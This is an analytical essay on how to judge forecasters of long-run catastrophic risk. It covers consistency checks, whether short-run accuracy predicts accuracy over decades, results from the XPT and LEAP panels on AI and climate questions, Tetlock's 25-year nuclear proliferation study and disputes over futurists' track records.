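An organiser can check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with one another as soon as the person submits them. For long-horizon questions, the most useful check compares forecasts of the same risk over different periods. If a disaster has a constant chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

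| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 63.4% |

For small risks over short periods, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives nearly the correct cumulative risk. At 1% a year for a century, multiplying gives 100%, but the correct figure is 63.4%.

If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over a century means about 0.105% a year and 2.6% over the first 25 years. A forecaster who gives 10% for the century and 8% for the first 25 years may have made a mistake, or may believe that most of the danger will come early, as many people who worry about AI do. The organiser should ask why the forecaster chose those numbers before counting them as an error.

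Failures on other checks cannot be explained this way. These checks would catch the XPT forecasters who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and anyone who rates extinction as more likely than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The 2022 report by Karger and colleagues gives the examples that war in the next three years cannot be less likely than war in any one of those years, and war anywhere cannot be less likely than war in one region. It recommends that forecasters do practice exercises before they start, to help them avoid these errors.

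Consistency is some evidence of skill. Himmelstein and colleagues list it among the traits that predict accuracy, and the reciprocal-scoring experiment excluded 72 participants who had given logically impossible forecasts on at least two questions. But someone who puts a risk at 0.01% a year and 1% a century is just as consistent as someone who says 1% a year and 63.4% a century. A consistency check can identify carelessness or confusion, but it can't be used to determine which of these two people is right.

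The 2026 survey of economists used coherence checks to filter answers. Respondents forecast economic growth both overall and in a rapid-AI scenario, and the two forecasts had to be consistent. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. The overall forecast should be 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2%, or 4.4%. If the economist instead gave 3% overall, the economy would have to shrink by about 0.3% without rapid progress, which the economist probably did not intend.

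The survey's organisers let participants update their answers, filtered the data before the main analysis and tested how much the checks affected the results. This last step guards against selection bias from the filtering. If people who expect drastic change find it harder to give consistent numbers, removing them would make the panel look more conservative than it was.

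## Does short-run accuracy show whose long-run forecasts to trust?

Superforecaster pools, leaderboards and short tests all identify people who forecast well over weeks or months. There is little evidence that the same people also forecast well over decades, and showing that a selection method strongly predicts short-run accuracy does not make up for that.

### From a test score to the year 2100

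The Forecasting Proficiency Test explained 75% of the variance in short-run accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. Suppose, for illustration, that short-run accuracy has a correlation of 0.2 with long-run accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues have checked some forecasts after 25 years, but nobody can yet measure how accurate forecasts of extinction by 2100 are.

It is tempting to multiply the two correlations and conclude that the test has a correlation of 0.17 with long-run accuracy. That is only one possibility. To see the others, put all three measures on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and separate out the part of each that goes with short-run accuracy:

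test score = 0.87 × short-run accuracy + 0.5 × *a*

long-run accuracy = 0.2 × short-run accuracy + 0.98 × *b*

Here *a* is everything else that affects the test score, and *b* is everything else that affects long-run accuracy. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with short-run accuracy. Their multipliers are the square roots of the share of variance that short-run accuracy leaves unexplained, which is 25% for the test score (√0.25 = 0.5) and 96% for long-run accuracy (√0.96 ≈ 0.98).

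If *c* is the correlation between *a* and *b*, the correlation between the test and long-run accuracy is

0.87 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.98 × *c*, or about 0.17 + 0.49*c*

If the test works only through short-run skill, *c* is 0 and the answer is 0.17. But *c* could in principle be anything from −1 to 1, so the answer could range from about −0.32 to 0.66.

A positive *c* would mean that the test measures something that matters more over decades than over months, perhaps skill at adding up a risk over many years. A negative *c* would mean that the test rewards a habit that doesn't help in the short run and does some harm in the long run. The extremes are unrealistic, because *b* includes luck, which no test can predict. Still, the two starting correlations aren't enough to show whether high scorers will do better or worse than low scorers. With a test this good, high scorers are certain to do better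 only if the correlation between short-run and long-run accuracy is above 0.5.

Even with the middle figure of 0.17, the test would be much less useful for choosing long-run forecasters than short-run ones. Suppose an organiser admits the top 20% of candidates, who score an average of 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. On short-run questions, their expected average accuracy is 0.87 × 1.4, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than 89% of all candidates. On long-run questions, it is 0.17 × 1.4, or about 0.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than 60% of candidates and a small improvement on choosing at random.

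### What the XPT's resolved questions showed

The XPT's participants forecast both near-term events and extinction by 2100, so researchers can compare each person's answers on the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. (The earlier count was 59 questions, but the figure of 172 presumably counts each date in a question separately.)

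Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Choosing people with a forecasting record or relevant knowledge may have helped, but some of the gap may reflect effort, because XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

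However, individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

A forecaster could have done well on many of the 38 questions by assuming that the next three years would resemble the last three. Extinction by 2100 would be the most extreme break with the past, and success at predicting continuity is poor evidence that someone can judge how likely it is.

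Over this period, taking the median of a group's forecasts would have improved accuracy several times as much as choosing the better group between superforecasters and experts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend.

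Before these results, researchers had little evidence for choosing between the two groups. In 2023 *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* preferred the superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe for three reasons. Participants with lower estimates had been better at predicting other people's forecasts, those with high estimates showed a sign of pessimism, and there was what its author called "scant evidence" on track records, including a study in which superforecasters were better than academics at estimating the range in which the effects of development programmes would fall. The XPT's near-equal scores do not support the third reason, but they come from different subjects and do not overturn the earlier study.

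### Faster AI, slower climate technology

The two groups tied overall, but results differed greatly by subject. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
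| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence because the outcomes were far from independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and the same improvement raised their scores in mathematics and in reading. Someone who foresaw it would have done well on all four questions, so the four results amount to little more than one observation.

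On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

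On all of these questions, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their ranking therefore depended on how many questions the tournament asked about each subject. An organiser choosing people to judge AI risk has some reason to give the AI questions more weight. The experts' advantage on those questions counts in their favour, but it is based on one surprise and on predictions about what AI can do, not about whether it will kill people.

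### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for a link between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. It divided participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and compared the groups' median estimates. The correlations between accuracy and the estimates for each source of risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

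In the XPT, the most accurate forecasters as a group gave neither higher nor lower risk estimates than everyone else. This undermines a common argument for trusting low estimates. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed on much lower risks, an organiser could have taken that as a reason to lower the panel's figure, or to raise it if they had agreed on much higher ones.

The result leaves open whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, because nobody knows how accurate the estimates for 2100 are. Suppose the true risk is 3%, skilled forecasters all give answers between 2% and 4%, and unskilled forecasters are split evenly between 0.1% and 20%. Skill would then have no rank correlation with the size of the estimate, yet the skilled forecasters would be much closer to the truth.

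Comparing how widely the estimates vary within each group would help detect such a pattern. If the most accurate quarter of participants agreed much more closely than the least accurate quarter, they might be converging on the right answer because they are more skilled. But they might also have read the same articles and made the same mistake, so closer agreement would be only weak evidence.

### What a study of this size could miss

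A correlation near zero can also mean that a study is too imprecise to find a link. With 169 people, sampling error alone gives a correlation of zero a margin of error of about ±0.15 (1.96/√169). A study of this size would usually miss a true correlation of 0.1, and detecting one reliably would take nearly 800 people. For the experts or the superforecasters alone, the margin is a little over ±0.2.

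The short-run scores are also noisy, because they rest on only 38 questions. Many of these share a cause, as the four on AI do, so they carry less information than 38 independent questions would. If half the variation in scores is luck, their correlation with any other measure shrinks to about 71% (√0.5) of its true size, and more luck would shrink it further.

The XPT's participants were also unusually alike in skill. This causes range restriction, in which a correlation that is clear in a wide population weakens within a selected group. Suppose a university admits only applicants with excellent marks in a mathematics exam. Marks might predict success very well among all applicants but hardly at all among those admitted, because their marks are nearly the same and other differences matter more.

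The XPT's organizers had already chosen superforecasters for their accuracy and experts for their knowledge. The public sample scored almost two standard deviations below the median participant, which suggests that scores would have varied much more in a less selected group. A link that is weak among participants could therefore still be stronger among people in general.

There is a standard formula for the effect. If the correlation in the wide population is *r*, and the selected group has only a fraction *u* of the population's spread in skill, the correlation within the group is

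*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

The table applies it to a group with half the usual spread, then assumes that luck accounts for half the variation in the group's scores. Both figures are illustrative, since the true values for the XPT are unknown.

| Correlation in a wide population | In a group with half the spread | With noisy scores as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
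| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

A study like the XPT's, with a margin of error of ±0.15, would probably miss a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 in the wider population but detect one of 0.5 or more. So the finding is evidence against a strong link between forecasting skill and how high a person's risk estimates are, but it is little evidence either way about a weak one.

Range restriction also means that the value of screening by short-run accuracy depends on the candidate pool. If the panel will consist of superforecasters and established experts anyway, the correlation within that group is the relevant one, and ranking the members by short-run accuracy may add little. A screen could be more useful than the XPT suggests for an organiser choosing from the general public, because the relevant correlation is then the one across that wider group.

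### Short and long timelines to advanced AI

A later survey, which covered only AI, compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs. The website AI Digest collected forecasts of AI's progress during 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior, recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

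People who expected these machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with shorter timelines had tended to predict higher benchmark scores. This could make them more accurate on tests such as Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which the best score was 82% and the median forecast was 62%. But it could make them less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks on which the best score was 80.9% and the median forecast was 88%.

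Some individuals with very short timelines did well. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then advances very quickly. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. That should count against assuming that people with such views are bad forecasters. But three people are a small sample, and all three did worst on questions where they had predicted too much progress.

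Short-run results might not settle the disagreement about timelines, even with thousands of participants. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they do not think benchmarks measure what matters. It gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, two well-known forecasters whose timelines differ largely for this reason. If two people make the same predictions about next year but draw different conclusions from them, next year's results cannot show which of them is right.

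The same survey also shows the risk of judging forecasters on one type of question. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the same participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Forecasts for 2050 depend on both how well AI performs and how fast companies and consumers pay for it.

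### Accurate and inaccurate members of LEAP's public sample

LEAP's organisers already had forecasting scores from other studies for some members of its public sample. Murphy and colleagues used these scores to check whether careless or confused respondents explained why the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. They correlated each person's past accuracy with their answer to each LEAP question.

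Across the questions, the rank correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.27, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Even the strongest correlation explained only about 7% of the variation in ranks (0.27²). Several were statistically significant, so chance did not explain the whole pattern, but accurate people did not consistently expect either more or less progress.

Less accurate members of the public expected AI to advance faster in drug discovery, self-driving taxis and solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and to use more electricity, but more accurate members expected more investment in AI and more people using it for companionship. Keeping only the most accurate people would therefore have raised some of the public's forecasts and lowered others, all by modest amounts.

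Range restriction is probably less of a problem in this sample than in the XPT, because nobody needed a forecasting record or relevant job to join. Some restriction remains, since the organisers invited people who had been highly engaged in earlier projects. As in the XPT, the correlations are with people's beliefs, not with whether those beliefs will turn out to be right.

### How LEAP's forecasts have fared so far

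LEAP should eventually provide a better test, because experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions over several years. Murphy and colleagues plan to score probabilities with the Brier score. For quantities, members give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and each has its own scoring rule. At the 25th percentile, the penalty per point of error is three times as large for a forecast that is too high as for one that is too low. If the answer is 40, a 25th-percentile forecast of 30 gets a penalty of 0.25 × 10, or 2.5, and a forecast of 50 gets a penalty of 0.75 × 10, or 7.5. Members therefore minimize their expected penalty by giving a number that they think the answer has a 25% chance of falling below.

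Most questions in the first three waves are about 2027 or later. One exception was about the best score on FrontierMath by 1 January 2026. The organisers had told members that the best score was 19% in April 2025, and by Epoch AI's count it was 40.7% at the end of the year.

For the end of 2030, the median expert forecast a score of 75% and the median member of the public forecast 50%. In less than a year, AI had covered about 70% of the distance from the starting score to 50%. The public's forecast now looks too low and the experts' looks better by comparison, though the score could still exceed both.

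#### The Millennium Prize question

The largest surprise so far came on the question about the Millennium Prize Problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about a year after the survey closed in mid-September 2025.

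The timing was a surprise, even though the event itself was not surprising to someone who had considered it 60% likely. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires a two-year wait, so a solution must appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. The median expert gave only a 20% chance that any solution would meet that 2028 deadline, and AI produced one more than two years before it.

The formal question is still open, but the 2027 version will almost certainly resolve as "no" because of the two-year wait. The institute may also take longer than two years. More than seven years passed between publication and the award for the only Millennium problem it had recognised as solved when LEAP asked.

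If the institute recognises the solution by the end of 2030, the median expert and the median superforecaster will each receive a Brier score of about 0.63, because they gave nearly the same probability. The event is therefore good evidence of how fast AI has improved, but it barely helps in deciding which group to trust.

It is more informative about differences within the groups. A quarter of experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, for a Brier score of 0.25 or better, while another quarter had put it at 10% or less, for a score of 0.81 or worse. Even these scores need careful interpretation, as LEAP's summary of their reasoning shows. Many people with high forecasts cited the Google DeepMind chief's statement that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Some with low forecasts argued that AI of the current kind could not produce the necessary ideas, while others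 gave low forecasts because of the two-year rule.

Two forecasters could have given the same 10% probability, one because they doubted AI's abilities and the other because they expected a slow committee. They would receive the same score, but only the first was wrong about AI. An organiser deciding whose view of AI in 2050 to trust should read forecasters' explanations as well as their scores.

The question also raises doubts about using short-run accuracy to screen forecasters. Members of the public who had scored better in earlier studies tended to give AI a lower chance of solving a Millennium problem. The link was weak, and the more accurate people may have paid more attention to the rules. Still, choosing them for their past accuracy would have moved the public's forecast in the wrong direction on the most striking AI result since the panel began.

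#### When AI matches the superforecasters

In LEAP's fifth wave, respondents predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the earliest date of any group, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

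The announcement does not settle the question, because drawing level does not count as winning, but the group that forecast the earliest date looks closest so far. Superforecasters also expected more from AI in drug discovery than experts did. Their median forecast was that AI-discovered drugs would account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. Superforecasters do not always expect slower AI progress than experts do, so an organiser cannot correct their forecasts by adding a fixed amount.

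### Forecasts that change before they resolve

People sometimes revise a long-run forecast years before anyone can score it. In its first wave, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The scale ran from 5, for a successful product such as a brand of windscreen wipers, to 10, for an event comparable to the rise of humans. LEAP asked again nine months later, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

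| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Both groups raised their answers, but superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts, and the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. By their own later judgment, superforecasters' first answers had been further off than experts' were. This is modest evidence for the experts' original view. It does not show that either group is right about 2040, and the institute will never resolve this question because the scale is subjective. Good forecasters should also change their minds when the evidence changes, so a large revision can be a sign of skill.

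Large revisions limit how accurate a series of forecasts can have been. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Whatever the true date, at least one of those medians must be wrong by six and a half years or more. Both may have been reasonable at the time, but a reader who relied on the first would soon have had to change plans. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

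### The XPT questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover American spending on computer research, the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work.

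Participants also forecast global temperatures, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture and the share of electricity from wind and solar power. Questions on more direct dangers cover the use of nuclear weapons and international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people. Both groups predicted about two such emergencies by 2030, so the outcome will not help to choose between them.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the results to test whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, and whether the best eight-year forecasters have distinctive views on extinction. The first comparison would replace the assumed correlation of 0.2 with a measured one, though over eight years rather than 78. It would also avoid the main weakness of the earlier result, which compared people's accuracy with their beliefs rather than with their later accuracy.

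The same 169 people will supply the data, so the estimate will still be rough. A measured correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.05 to 0.34. AI could also affect many of the answers at once. If it transforms research, employment and the software industry by 2030, people who expected rapid progress will do well on all of those questions, as they did on the benchmarks. The institute could check for this by calculating each person's accuracy with and without the AI questions. If the same people were still more accurate on climate and health, general forecasting skill would be a more likely explanation than one correct belief about AI.

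## What do forecasts checked after 25 years show?

Tetlock and colleagues have already checked forecasts over 25 years, while the XPT's 2030 results will cover eight. The forecasts were made in 1988 and 1997 and concerned nuclear weapons and national borders. Experts on nuclear proliferation forecast it better than other educated people, even 25 years ahead, but experts on border disputes had no advantage in forecasting borders. The researchers grouped people by knowledge, not track record, so the results can't show how superforecasters would have done.

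### The questions and the experts

The forecasts come from Expert Political Judgment, an earlier Tetlock project that mostly covered the next one to five years. Experts in that project struggled to beat people from other fields. Few people expected any skill 25 years out, so Tetlock asked the longer-range questions only occasionally, and the samples are small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

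The researchers chose subjects in which change is slow but not negligible. Participants estimated the chance that each of 21 possible proliferators would officially declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one verified test explosion. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, force or negotiation. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero.

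Participants largely classified themselves as experts or non-experts. In 1988 the researchers counted as experts the four of 13 participants who agreed that a good portion of their career had involved studying nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997 participants rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 and were told to choose 4 or 5 only if they had written articles or other analysis on the topic. Eleven of the 34 qualified as experts on proliferation and nine on borders, and the same person could qualify on both.

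### Better forecasts on weapons but not on borders

The table compares average Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two simple formulas. One formula always predicted no change. The other gave every case the true rate of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Others | True rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
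| Proliferation | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Over all periods, proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

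Tetlock and colleagues expected proliferation experts to exaggerate the danger, but the experts raised fewer false alarms than the other forecasters. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Critics of the XPT suspected its experts of overstating risks in their own fields. The proliferation result shows that specialists don't always do so, though it concerns different people and a different subject.

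*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, adds a measure called the area under the curve (AUC). For nuclear proliferation, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for a country that went nuclear is higher than one for a country that did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Experts' AUC was 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while other forecasters' was 0.93 and 0.89. At 25 years, then, experts ranked the wrong country higher about 3% of the time and other forecasters about 11%. For border forecasts, both groups' AUC fell from about 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25.

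Tetlock and colleagues also project the scores beyond 25 years, with a curve that starts at zero and can never exceed 1:

Brier score after *t* years = 1 / (1 + (*t*/α)^−β)

The curve's parameters, α and β, are chosen to fit the available scores. A curve that passes through the experts' scores of 0.02 at five years and 0.05 at 25 years reaches about 0.11 at 100 years. That is far better than the 0.25 someone would score by always answering 50%, but 0.25 is a low standard for rare events. Someone who had answered zero for every country would have scored 0.12 at 25 years. The projection also assumes that whatever made proliferation predictable will last for a century.

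### Three countries and a near miss

Only three countries in the sample changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The researchers had asked about two of them in both survey years, which gives five positive cases out of 42. Their significance test compares the groups across 126 combinations of country, survey year and period, but many of these share an outcome. For example, Pakistan's 1998 tests settled its 5-, 10- and 25-year questions from 1997. The evidence is therefore much weaker than the reported *p*-value of less than 0.001 suggests.

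The five-year results rest on the least evidence. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a government acting whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of real cases, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. But Pakistan in 1997 was the only real case at that range, and the 82% means that nine of the 11 experts who judged it gave forecasts of at least 30%. Even the 25-year questions test less than their name suggests, because no country went nuclear more than 18 years after a forecast.

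The next table shows the average 25-year forecasts for the countries that worried people most. The last two columns give the Brier score of each average.

| Country | Went nuclear? | Experts | Others | Experts' score | Others' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
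| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Roughly three-quarters of the experts' advantage on this measure comes from India, North Korea and Pakistan. On Iran, the experts did worse than the others because they gave a higher probability, 0.52 against 0.46, that it would go nuclear. If it had, the experts would have scored (0.52 − 1)², or 0.23, and the others (0.46 − 1)², or 0.29, so the experts would have done better.

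Tetlock and colleagues rescored all the proliferation forecasts as if Iran had gone nuclear, and the experts' advantage rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. It fell to 0.36 when the researchers assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed. The advantage therefore does not depend on Iran alone, although Tetlock and colleagues warn that it would have disappeared if still more countries had followed.

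The averages also suggest that an organiser would have gained only a limited amount by inviting only experts. The experts' and generalists' averages both ranked India, North Korea and Pakistan above Iran, Iraq and the six other non-nuclear countries that the reply names, though the generalists' numbers were less decisive.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997, participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This is the study's closest question to those put to existential-risk panels.

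| Years ahead | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war had broken out by 2022, so the experts have better scores so far. But people who give a disaster a low probability always score better than those who give it a higher one until it happens. Had a nuclear war broken out before 2007, the experts' average Brier score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues conclude more generally that a shock will discredit the best forecasters whenever experts had dismissed it more firmly than others did.

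Choosing experts would hardly have changed the forecasts for the next 50 and 100 years. Views on nuclear deterrence mattered far more. The correlation between seeing deterrence as fragile and expecting nuclear war within a century was 0.77, while proliferation experts and the others held almost identical views on deterrence. The correlation is rough because it comes from only 34 people, but it suggests that an organiser could pick two equally expert panels and get very different forecasts.

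### Why expertise helped on only one subject

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of three commentators on the study, attributes the split to differences in what he calls causal regularity. Everyone can predict the result when causes are very regular, as with the forecast that Norway will not build a nuclear weapon, and nobody can when they are very irregular. Expertise helps in between, where patterns exist but outsiders can't easily see them.

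To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs certain materials and engineering skills, and its leaders must decide that the weapon is worth the sanctions. Borders, by contrast, change in many unrelated ways, so someone who has studied Quebec may know little about Ethiopia and Eritrea. Poast adds in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed reader of the news to miss important facts and overestimate how easy a bomb is to build.

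Etel Solingen, the third commentator, suggests that the generalists relied too heavily on the theory that states with dangerous neighbours will acquire nuclear weapons if they can, while the experts also considered domestic politics and international pressure. The average forecasts fit this account fairly well. Eight non-nuclear countries would be risks under the theory, and the generalists gave higher forecasts than the experts for all but Germany and Iran.

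All three commentators wrote after seeing the results, and a rule that fits two subjects might fail on a third. Proliferation has not always looked predictable. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted 25 or more nuclear states, but 60 years later there were nine. O'Neil calls predictions of proliferation since the 1950s "almost wholly unreliable". Unlike their predecessors, the experts of 1988 and 1997 could learn from decades of false alarms.

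AI catastrophe is probably irregular in Treisman's sense. Experts have no past cases from which to learn the usual steps, whereas the border experts at least had earlier secessions to study. The possible routes to catastrophe also differ greatly, since a pathogen designed with AI and a system that escapes human control would have little in common. Forecasting AI's abilities looks more like forecasting proliferation, because progress depends on chips, money and skilled staff that specialists can track. The XPT's experts did beat its superforecasters at forecasting AI benchmarks.

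Some people would say AI catastrophe is more like proliferation. If they think a few identifiable conditions would be enough to cause it, they have a reason to trust whoever understands those conditions best. But worried and unworried experts disagree in large part about whether such conditions exist, so an organiser can't use causal regularity to choose between them without first taking a side.

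Poast also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts are the right test of an expert. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability, but he assumed that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so simply marking his forecast as a failure would ignore the condition it depended on. A warning about AI may likewise assume that governments do nothing. An organiser who wants to learn from such a forecast later should record its condition along with the number.

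### Why older forecasts teach so little

The study is unusual because most long-range forecasts are almost impossible to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a usable record of such forecasts on behalf of Open Philanthropy and found little of value.

Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing or inconsistent. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time may have been well calibrated at 50% confidence or overconfident at 90%. Studies also rarely included a simple baseline to show how hard the questions were.

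Muehlhauser also found that forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate, since hardly anyone had made definite plans to check the results. Even where one group did better, the studies were seldom designed to show why. The old questions may also differ from those readers care about now. The Good Judgment Project avoided many of these problems, but its questions closed too soon to test long-range forecasting.

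The 25-year study solves the problems of wording, probabilities and baselines, but it does not establish whether expertise itself affects forecasts. Nobody can randomly assign people to spend a career on nuclear weapons, and people who choose that career may differ from other educated people in ways that also affect their forecasts.

### The dispute over futurists

Futurists, who write about the distant future for a living, have left a much larger but messier record. In *futurist predictions*, Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil's admirers had put his accuracy at 86%, but Luu got 7% by scoring the same list of predictions they cited.

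A report by Arb Research gave three science-fiction writers better marks, judging Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35% of the time. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the report to learn how far to trust forecasts about AI, thought the record looked fine. Luu disagreed, and *dan luu on futurist predictions* objects to Luu's way of judging track records. Another reader complained that Luu refused to grade predictions hedged with words like "may", which leaves only those stated with confidence.

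The results depend heavily on who scores the predictions. Arb gave two points for a clear success, one for an ambiguous case or near miss, and none for a clear failure. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model re-score some of Asimov's predictions on the same scale, and it gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten that could be matched. Spicer considers Brier scores unsuitable for such texts because their writers seldom give probabilities.

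Luu argues that the better predictors had deep knowledge of their subject and learned from their mistakes. That would favour choosing experts, which agrees with the proliferation result. But Luu picked the successful examples, including Bill Gates and the engineer Steve Yegge, from memory after finding none in the Wikipedia list. Luu acknowledges that many other people with deep knowledge may have made bad predictions that nobody remembers.

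*Futurism's Track Record* reports a more specific impression, not based on a systematic survey, that futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become technically possible, too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the social effects. If that is right, a forecaster's success at predicting AI's abilities would be weak evidence that they can judge whether and when AI will cause a catastrophe.

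### Long-run tests of people with track records

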